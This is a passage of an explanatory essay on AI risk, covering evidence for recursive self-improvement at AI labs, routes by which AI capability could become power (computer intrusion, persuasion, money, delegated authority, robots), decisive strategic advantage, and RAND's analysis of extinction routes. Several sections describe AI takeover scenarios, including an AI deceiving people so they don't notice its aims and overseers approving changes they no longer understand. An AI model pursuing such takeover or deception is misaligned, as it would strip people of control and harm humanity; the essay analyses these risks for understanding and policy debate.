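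This result is uncertain. Acceleration requires the ratio of λ to β to be above 1, and the central estimates for the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of them the 90 percent interval extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38. A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, while economists usually expect it to be less than twice as fast. Compute grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from the extra compute, which would make the true ratio lower. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also mention that accounting for other factors could raise the ratio, such as improvements made after a model's initial training, which most estimates leave out.

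### How strong the loop is now

The calculation above assumes that AI does all of the research, which it does not yet do. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how close the current mix of people and AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems alone would be enough to keep speeding up progress, with no growth in the number of people or the amount of compute.

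They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In past data, a gain of one point corresponds to roughly 15 percent more effective compute, which can come from better algorithms. They also assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year, so making algorithms 15 percent more efficient takes about 15 percent more effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by at least 15 percent, which is enough to find the improvements needed for the next point.

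To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used two Claude models 16 points apart on the index. Anthropic's staff had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that gain is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop may have been even weaker.

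However, 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. The threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to about 11 percent if the return to research effort were 1.4 rather than 1, and 1.4 is close to the ratio that Chan and colleagues use. So the calculation suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but it doesn't show that the threshold is far away.

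Cunningham and colleagues also weigh evidence that doesn't fit into the formula. In favour of acceleration, they cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models for its own staff grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that the company has come to find them much more useful. They also cite a forecast by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), sees a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Even if that happened, it would not prove an acceleration, because an AI system might do all of the work no faster than people do.

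However, AI companies may run short of compute, power, money or good data, and AI systems may quickly use up the improvements they are best at finding. Politics could also slow progress. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Alternatively, AI might speed up only some of the research. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still use half as much as before, and progress would then stall until someone improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt. They also think AI is more likely to accelerate first in skills where a computer can check the result, such as programming and mathematics, than in everything at once. An AI system could then become extremely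 good at making its own code run faster while remaining mediocre at running a hospital.

### A threshold that is hard to see

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold with a number that resembles the reproduction number of a disease:

R<sub>AI</sub> = χa / σ

In this formula, a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. Part of that benefit is lost because some ideas fail in testing or never reach the next model, and χ is the fraction that survives. The last term, σ, is how much harder further progress becomes as capability rises. For example, if a gain would make later research 6 percent more productive, half of that benefit survives, and research becomes 2 percent harder, then R<sub>AI</sub> is 1.5 and each gain leads to a larger one. If research becomes 4 percent harder instead, R<sub>AI</sub>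 is 0.75 and the effect of each gain dies away.

The formula doesn't include how much money or compute a company uses. In Burtsev's basic model, more of either makes progress faster but doesn't change whether it is self-amplifying. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of a self-amplifying loop. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before matters for judging how soon dangerous systems could arrive, but more money or compute could produce the same pattern without a loop. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may also look like ordinary progress for some time. It can cross while people still do part of the work, and several laboratories that learn from each other can cross together even if none would alone.

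Burtsev's simulations show that the loop could greatly shorten the time to superintelligence, though he chose their inputs to illustrate different outcomes, not to predict dates. Without feedback, the simulated world reaches AGI after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. Weak feedback that never crosses the threshold brings AGI forward by less than three years and superintelligence by about 22. With the strongest feedback he tried, superintelligence follows AGI in less than six months. In every run that crosses the threshold, the self-amplifying period eventually ends as research gets harder, unless someone finds a new approach with more room for improvement.

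### What AI companies report

Much of the direct evidence about the loop comes from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The Decoder reported a share of over 90 percent. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

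These numbers show that people work differently, but they are weak evidence of how much faster the research goes. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. An October 2025 post published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90 percent of the code. AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. People also have to review the code, which has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

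The fourfold gain in productivity comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff. They compared their output with what they thought they would have produced without AI, which is difficult to judge. A 2025 study found that AI tools slowed programmers down, though the tools have improved a lot since then. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower than its staff reported. The company also stands to gain from looking far ahead of its rivals. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account, along with a lot of sincere belief.

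Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would not show how much faster AI improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity increase about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research rejects this estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that the pace would double if people did their work about five times as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

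Anthropic has since tried to measure how much of its research AI does. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude leads about a quarter of the work, meaning that it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. The share that Claude led rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

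A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is striking, even if the ratings are rough. But the ratings are not independent, because one Claude model was rating the work of others, and the share of tasks doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also speeds up many of the tasks that people still lead. The tasks that remain unautomated limit the total speedup. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and the other 10 percent took as long as before, research would go only ten times as fast.

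Anthropic's tests suggest which tasks those might be. In one test, models try to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Mythos Preview makes the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People set the goal of this task in advance, and a computer can measure the result. Claude has been much weaker at choosing goals, deciding which results to trust and recognizing a dead end.

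This weakness may be shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that knew how each session had ended preferred the AI's suggestion over the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time when the suggestion came from the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent when it came from Mythos Preview in April 2026. The increase suggests that the models' judgement is improving. The results don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong.

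### Limits on computing power and experiments

Millions of AI systems doing research would still have to share the same chips. They would need compute both to run and to do experiments, because often the only way to find out whether a new training method works is to train a model with it. OpenAI devoted about 10 percent of its research compute to final training runs in 2024, and most of the rest went to experiments. Adding researchers without adding compute would therefore speed up research by much less than the increase in their number.

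How much this matters depends on the size of the experiments. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. If small experiments can predict what will work in large models, the limit is much looser. Scaling laws show that such predictions are sometimes possible. But some improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help far more at large scale. Even if AI researchers found excellent algorithms of this kind, they might have to wait years for enough chips to benefit from them.

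Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling of software quality takes less than three months. Progress could continue at that pace only if most improvements didn't require a full new training run. Developers can improve an existing model with further training or better tools, and more efficient methods can shorten the runs, but nobody knows how much time this can save.

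These limits seem more serious than the general tendency for ideas to get harder to find, because adding more AI researchers can't easily overcome them. They limit how fast AI can improve but would not stop it from improving. AI companies are also still adding compute quickly, and revenue from better models pays for more.

### Whether AI can supply the new ideas

Klainerman accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for instance, finds better algorithms, including some that help train the language model it runs on. He considers this radically different from a process that keeps improving without people. He compares the pursuit of such a process to attempts to make life in the laboratory. After seventy years, chemists can produce many of the components of a cell, but they can't get them to work together and sustain each other. He also doubts that AI can invent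 new concepts, including in AI research, where he expects people to keep supplying the major new ideas.

The comparison with life is weaker than it looks, because AI companies already have a working research process and are handing its tasks over to models one at a time, while chemists have no half-artificial cell whose natural parts they can replace one by one. The feedback loop of models helping to improve models can become powerful while people still choose the direction of the research. Anthropic adds that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

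Klainerman's doubt about new ideas is harder to answer, and it matters most for how far the loop could go. If he is right, AI might quickly make the improvements that present methods allow and then have to wait for a person to think of something new. That would be the temporary acceleration in Burtsev's model. Nobody knows how capable AI would be by then, and it might already have passed the human level in most kinds of work.

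The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer is also unsure how far the loop will go, but he is much more worried. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he concedes that there is less direct evidence for recursive self-improvement than for AI's ability to break into computers, and that the process could stall. In an informal experiment, he asked an ordinary AI system to train the largest language model it could. It did so from a single request, then tested ways to improve the result, apparently with some success. The new model was poor, as expected with so little compute. The experiment showed that AI can carry out many of the steps without help, but not that it can build something better than itself.

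Conitzer mainly complains that people have no clear way to think about what would follow if the process did take off. At a meeting in October 2026, he joined a group that tried to list conditions that would justify going ahead. The suggestions ranged from better computer security to ensuring that the resulting AI didn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members were imagining completely different outcomes. Some safeguards might also be weaker than they sound. A rule that people must approve each step would keep them formally in charge, but they might eventually approve changes they no longer understood because an AI system had assured them the changes were safe.

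## How capability turns into power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate about AI should be about power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Someone can be intelligent and have little power, like a brilliant chemist in a prison cell. Similarly, an AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis would not gain a laboratory, a bank account or employees by doing so.

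An AI's answer changes nothing until someone or something acts on it, which takes materials, money, time and usually permission. The AI also needs the kind of ability that the work requires. AI has passed the bar exam, but as Narayanan points out in a set of slides, lawyers don't answer bar exam questions all day. He also describes a gap between capability and reliability. A system that gets each step of a plan right nine times out of ten and never notices its mistakes will complete a 20-step plan correctly only about 12 percent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor helped write a February 2026 paper that, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring the reliability of agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

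An AI system can also gain power without people losing it. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* treats these as separate events and asks what has to be true for the first to lead to the second. For example, a hospital that lets an AI system run its heating gives the system a little power but can quickly take it back.

### What number and speed add

Suppose a developer runs a million copies of a model, each as good as a skilled person and each working at ten times human speed. In one year they do

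1,000,000 × 10 = 10 million person-years of work,

which is about what the whole workforce of the Netherlands does. The number is not fanciful, since it falls within the range that Chan and colleagues estimated for OpenAI alone.

But ten million person-years of work cannot shorten an experiment that takes a year. If a project needs nine years of thought followed by a one-year trial, thinking ten times as fast cuts the nine years to about eleven months, and the whole project from ten years to just under two. Adding copies speeds up the thinking further only if it can be split into parts done in parallel. A project that needs five one-year trials, each designed from the results of the last, takes at least five years no matter how many copies work on it. The copies could still choose the trials more carefully, replace some with simulations, or run several at once if they had enough laboratories.

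Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots, so a million of them may all miss a flaw that a much smaller and more varied group of people would catch.

Speed can weaken human control even if AI systems aren't trying to weaken it. Grace and Young (2024) set out this argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. People need time to make considered choices, so if events move too fast, their choices stop having much to do with what they want. Grace and Young also give the counterargument that AI can help people follow events and decide faster. For example, AI can summarize a long report for a minister, though this helps less if the summary is out of date by the time the minister has read it.

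### Science, weapons and computer systems

Scientific research probably offers the largest gains in power. AI systems do the thinking, using laboratories, materials and data that people supply, and this may produce a medicine, a cheaper battery or a weapon that no other army has. The obstacles are mostly physical and legal. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a lot of valuable knowledge, from the effects of drugs to those of economic policy, requires experiments on people, which societies won't let AI developers scale up quickly. They contrast AlphaZero, which mastered chess in hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because every test on a real road had to be reasonably safe.

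The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, disputes this in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the project attributes the long delay with self-driving cars to how much data AI needed, and argues that future systems may need less. This is a good argument about how much a system can learn from each trial, but it doesn't address how long each trial takes.

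An army can use AI to sort intelligence, plan supplies, steer drones or design weapons, but how much this helps depends on its margin over an enemy who is doing the same. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which is evidence of demand but not of how much the systems would help in a war. Weapons also need factories and crews, and the power normally goes to the government that commands them. An AI system would gain that power only if commanders let it give the orders, or if it took control of the weapons through their software.

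Breaking into computer systems involves far fewer physical steps. It requires skill at finding software flaws, some computing power and a connection to the target. An AI that gets in may gain secrets, money, control of machines, or computing power to run more copies of itself. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that AI systems found thousands of new vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. In tests that year, agents also got into the live systems of outside organizations. In early December, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reported that US security agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

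Defenders can use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them, and they can disconnect the most important machines from the internet. An owner who notices an intrusion can often shut the intruder out, so a night's access to a bank's computers is far from lasting control of the bank. But many organizations are slow to install fixes, and hacking is the route to power where AI is already strong and would face the least delay.

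### Persuasion and money

An AI system that can't act directly can still try to persuade people to act for it. If it has their attention and some of their trust, they may vote as it asks, give it a password or do a day's work for it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting political events. They think chance limits performance at both tasks and that skilled people are already close to the limit.

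The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be exactly at the level of the best humans. The most charismatic person in a village is rarely the most charismatic in the country, and a villager who had never left home could not have imagined someone as charismatic as Ronald Reagan. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they never meant a fixed biological limit. They say people improve as their tools do, including AI tools, and they doubt that forecasting is like chess, where huge amounts of calculation give a decisive edge.

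Neither side has settled the question, but the answer may matter less than the argument suggests. An AI that was only a competent persuader would still have a kind of influence no human speaker has had if it could hold a million private conversations at once. Most persuasion also doesn't require people to act against their interests. In Good's 1970 scenario, the machine gains influence by giving its operators sound advice. However, people have competing sources of advice, and they grow suspicious. The same newsletter noted in September 2025 that AI manipulation of elections, which many had predicted was imminent, had not happened.

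Money is a more ordinary way to get people to do things. An AI system can do work that customers pay for, and the money can buy computing power, equipment, lobbyists and human labour. But an AI system generally can't legally own anything, so the income belongs to the company that runs it. A system with plans of its own would need a human partner, a false identity or a company to act through. Competition also limits the gains. If a million copies of a model offer bookkeeping, the price of bookkeeping collapses, and if both sides in a lawsuit use AI, neither may gain an advantage.

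AI companies are already turning capability into money and money into more computing power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Commitments of this size also make it harder for a company to slow down, whatever its managers come to think about the danger.

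### Authority that people hand over

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organizations gradually give control to AI by delegating tasks, rather than AI taking it. A firm might let an agent draft its orders to suppliers, then send the small ones, then send all of them. Finally, the firm might close the department that used to handle the orders. The firm gives the agent standing permission to act in exchange for good work at a low price. This process requires neither superhuman ability nor a desire for power from the AI.

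Rosenbacke and colleagues say that people have control only if some identifiable person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time to make a difference, and has something to lose by not doing so. They distinguish this institutional control from technical control, such as a working off switch. An employee who has to approve 10,000 of an agent's decisions in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each, and so will almost never notice a reason to use the off switch, even if it works perfectly.

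Stock exchanges have solved a similar problem by setting in advance the price level at which trading stops, so nobody has to decide in a panic. For AI developers, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor with the authority to stop a system, and published figures for how long a system takes to build and how long it takes to check.

Grace and Young compare people surrounded by advanced AI to a child monarch, who has all the formal power but depends on advisers for every decision. They also give two counterarguments, that people already use software far better than they are at particular jobs without losing power to it, and that people can make AI systems compete for their business, as companies do. Both counterarguments are sound as long as people can tell good advice from bad. A driver finds out within the hour whether the navigation system chose a decent road, but a government may need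 ten years to find out whether it got good advice on pensions.

Liability, professional codes and regulation all slow this kind of delegation. A doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice is still responsible for the patient. These obstacles are stronger where a particular person is already legally responsible, and weaker inside a company that can organize its work as it likes.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI. But Narayanan also seems to expect people to delegate a great deal to it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, discusses a scenario of his in which AI makes most of the decisions for a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook, and objects that this would not be normal at all. The two expectations are compatible only if the chief executive can still overrule the AI and knows enough to recognize when that is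 necessary.

### Robots

Without robots, an AI system depends on people to run power stations, drive lorries and make computer chips. Butler noticed this dependence in 1863 and expected it to protect people for a while. Enough robots with good control software would end the dependence, because they could do the physical work without people. But somebody has to build the robots first, in factories that also take time to build, and the robots have to cope with breakages and unfamiliar rooms.

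AI is much further along in mathematics than in robotics. It proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In a debate that same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that within the next year AI would control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for the automation of all work is 2040. The AI Futures Project expects much faster change, but it also concedes that industrial uses face more barriers than office work does, especially if companies have to build robots and refit their factories.

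Slow progress in robotics matters more for whether AI could do without people than for whether it could gain power over them, since a system that can pay or persuade people can get physical work done without robots.

### The second-species argument

A more general argument skips the separate routes and infers from the history of life that greater ability brings power. Bostrom's comparison of humans with gorillas is one version. Grace and Young set out the argument in steps:

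1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they are better at thinking and at coordinating with each other.
2. If another "species" appears that is better than humans at both, it will come to dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. So AI will dominate humans.

One objection is that individual cleverness may not explain human dominance. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years as fairly scarce hunters, until the knowledge and tools passed down through generations had built up. This is a fair correction to the claim that cleverness made humans dominant, but it is little reason to worry less about AI, because AI systems start with much of what people have accumulated and can pass on what they learn far more easily than people can.

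In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, describes superintelligence as a collective system that has existed for thousands of years. On this view, AI would be a new part of the collective that made humans dominant, not a rival to it. That is a fair description of AI that people work with closely, but it fits less well if agents do most of the work among themselves. Weyl warns that separating AI from people makes it dangerous.

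Another objection is that intelligence doesn't bring dominance in general, since elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't dominated them. It may do so only above some threshold, such as the ability to invent technology and pass it on, and AI systems that do research would be above it. Grace and Young also point out that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without exterminating them, and that most colonies eventually became independent. But colonies could learn their rulers' technology and organize against them, and their rulers usually needed their labour. People might lack these advantages against a much more capable AI.

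The analogy is weakest in its second step, in the words "in the same way". People design AI systems, choose how to train them, can test them before release and use one system to monitor another, and own the buildings that house them. They also begin with all the world's money, weapons and legal authority. Gorillas had none of these advantages over humans. The comparison therefore shows that a large enough difference in ability can turn into power, but not that it must do so when the weaker side starts with every other advantage and knows what is coming.

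Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of species on a ladder of intelligence, arguing that intelligence has no single scale. The AI Futures Project replies that the same reasoning would prove that no machine can be larger than a person, since size could mean height, weight or volume, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger. Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even if it may be pointless to ask whether he was more intelligent than Einstein. This is a convincing reply about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't settle whether greater intelligence brings power, because power also depends on having the means to act.

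### Who could hold a decisive lead

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power that no opposition can overcome. A lead in AI becomes one only once its holder has converted it by one of these routes, and rivals can catch up in the meantime. Suppose a company is six months ahead and would need two years to turn its better AI into weapons, factories or political control. Its rivals would have equally good AI long before it finished. To stay ahead, the company would need a lead that kept growing, as it might if AI research sped itself up, or a way of gaining power that took weeks rather than years. Intrusion into computer systems matters so much in these arguments partly because it could be that fast.

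A single AI system might hold this power. A million copies of a model count as one system if they pursue the same goals and cooperate. Five companies that each run two leading models would then have ten systems between them. With several rival systems, perhaps none could overcome the others. Their rivalry would protect people only if some of the systems took people's side, because the rivals could also reach an agreement at people's expense.

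If AI systems do as they are told, whoever instructs them has the advantage. That could be a company, though a company depends on its staff, its electricity supply and the courts, and its government could take it over. A government with obedient AI might be harder to remove than any earlier one, because it would need fewer people to cooperate.

Rodriguez and Cox summarize *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The project's July 2026 proposal is meant to avoid both. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios reports in *First look* (2026) that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and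 colleagues (2026) likewise argue that people can keep meaningful control alongside AI only if relations among competing powers are stable enough. Rivals have accepted mutual verification before, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

AI could also become dangerous without any one system or company gaining a decisive lead. People could lose control if organizations everywhere handed their decisions to many different systems.

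### "AI as Normal Technology"

"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, is the best-known argument that capability will turn into power slowly. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions will decide what happens with AI, as they did with electricity and the internet, and that its effects will take decades. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They describe their view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

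"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI comes to affect society into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these into products. People and organizations then have to adopt the products, and finally reorganize their work and laws around them. Each stage takes time, and faster invention doesn't remove the delays in the later ones. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

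Their evidence comes partly from decisions with serious consequences. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Caution about newer methods seemed justified, because a tool for detecting sepsis that had looked accurate in its developer's own tests missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also argue that user counts exaggerate adoption. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day.

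Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside those systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A sudden jump in capability would therefore not refute their view, and they see little reason to change their minds because of a disappointing or impressive model. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

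### Replies, and what happened in 2026

The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of AI adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but one study found that 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51 percent used AI daily or several times a week. The project expects the outcome to depend mostly on how fast AI companies, governments and the military adopt AI, and much less on the rest of the economy.

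Narayanan and Kapoor reply that surveys of this kind lump together very different uses. In one survey a majority of doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes, and the share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11 to 12 percent in a year. They have the better case on the economy as a whole. But even if hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly, a few organizations that matter more could adopt it very quickly, and an AI system could be dangerous without being widely used.

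AI companies are the clearest example of rapid AI adoption in 2026. Within months, Anthropic's models came to lead about a quarter of its research work. Because the company was changing its own work, it didn't have to wait for regulators or cautious customers. However, the best models fail to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this kind of gap between test scores and useful work.

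In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work unsupervised and cooperate at least as well as the best people. They also agree that AI would not be a normal technology if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory because it would have to learn from long contact with the real world. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks automated AI research will probably produce it within ten years. Both camps say that today's AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

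Part of the statement is already out of date. Both camps, even the more alarmed one, expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by the end of 2026 it had settled several of the most famous problems in mathematics. Their prediction about ordinary life has held up so far. Both expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs.

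That combination supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that capability and power are different things more strongly than it supports the claim that people will keep the power. Most of the limits they describe are rules, habits and liabilities that people maintain, and an organization under pressure from competitors can drop them. The AI Futures Project adds that a superintelligence could help remove such limits, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* grants that adoption is slow where safety is critical but predicts that AI will change human life more than any earlier technology has.

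Williams, who leans towards the sceptics, concludes that their best arguments are about speed and scale. These arguments support a slower and more uneven transformation, but give no reason to expect AI to stop gaining influence. The disagreement about speed has also narrowed. In the debate that Patel published, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50 percent. They agreed that either figure is high enough that governments need a plan.

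## Whether that power could end or permanently disempower humanity

AI could give someone the power to cause a terrible disaster without giving anyone the power to end humanity. People often confuse the two when they argue about AI risk. If a model helped a terrorist make a dangerous virus, or brought down a country's power grid, some people would take it as evidence that AI could kill everyone, although nearly everyone would survive either event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step towards a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. Something has to go wrong, spread across the world, defeat the attempts to stop it and leave no way to recover. Even proof that AI could cause the first step would be weak evidence that it could cause a permanent catastrophe.

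### Four thresholds

The lowest threshold is a major disaster, which some researchers define as 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. The 1918 influenza passed it by killing between 1 and 5 percent of the world's people, according to *Extinction of the human species*. The next threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people today. The Black Death may have reached that level. In some models of a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, more than 5 billion people die, largely from famine. Other models show much less smoke and a milder famine.

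The gap between the death of a tenth of humanity and extinction is much larger than it sounds. A few thousand survivors might be enough for the species to recover. The population would have to halve 21 times to fall from 8.2 billion to 4,000, and a war that killed half of all people would account for only one of those halvings.

Permanent disempowerment doesn't have to kill anyone, so it doesn't belong on this scale. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of almost nine million, surrendered within a day. A strong power can usually take control of people with far fewer deaths than it would need to wipe them out. But no conqueror has kept control forever, and the German occupation lasted only five years because other countries were still fighting Germany.

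### RAND's search for a route to extinction

RAND, an American research organization, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction if some people would survive it.

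They examined three routes to extinction. For nuclear war, they found no plausible way for AI to cause it. The nine nuclear states have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. If an AI somehow launched them all, the result would be cataclysmic, but people live in too many places for the warheads to kill everyone, and they could not contaminate all of the world's farmland.

Engineered disease was harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer's team thought that engineered pathogens could probably kill an even larger share, but some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would need a way to reach them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction and would not rule it out.

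Deliberate climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make all of Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat, but was much less sure what AI would contribute beyond organizing the production and hiding it from governments.

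The team concluded that an AI would need all four of the following to succeed by any route:

- the aim of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep working without people to maintain it

An AI that killed most people within a year would also lose the workers it depended on, perhaps long before it had dealt with the survivors, unless it already had robots to replace them. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that a software update might one day put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. Keeping a whole industrial economy running, however, would take much more capable robots than those in use now.

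Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill everyone, though doing so would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, because that would mean giving up large benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. He favors instead reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous gases, watching for pandemics more closely and funding safety research.

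One valid objection to the study is that a system much cleverer than its authors would not have to choose from their three routes. But a route nobody can describe can't be tested, so the objection is a reason to be less confident in RAND's conclusion, not evidence for the opposite one. The RAND authors accept that a capable enemy might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. *Extinction of the human species* also treats combined disasters as a more plausible cause of extinction than a single disaster, but still regards total extinction as "a very high bar".

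A more serious problem is that RAND imagines the attack happening while the world is still free to resist, when survivors can hide and governments can investigate suspicious factories. If an AI had already taken permanent control, most of these obstacles would be gone. It could take centuries to cause extinction, and it could have robots built before it needed them. Extinction might then follow disempowerment, and the hard part would be gaining control.

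The requirement that an AI aim at extinction also applies only to deliberate killing. *Extinction of the human species* describes an AI that changes the environment on a huge scale for some other purpose and is indifferent to whether people survive. Such a system would need enormous power over the physical world, but it would not need a plan to kill anyone.

### What the biology experiments measured

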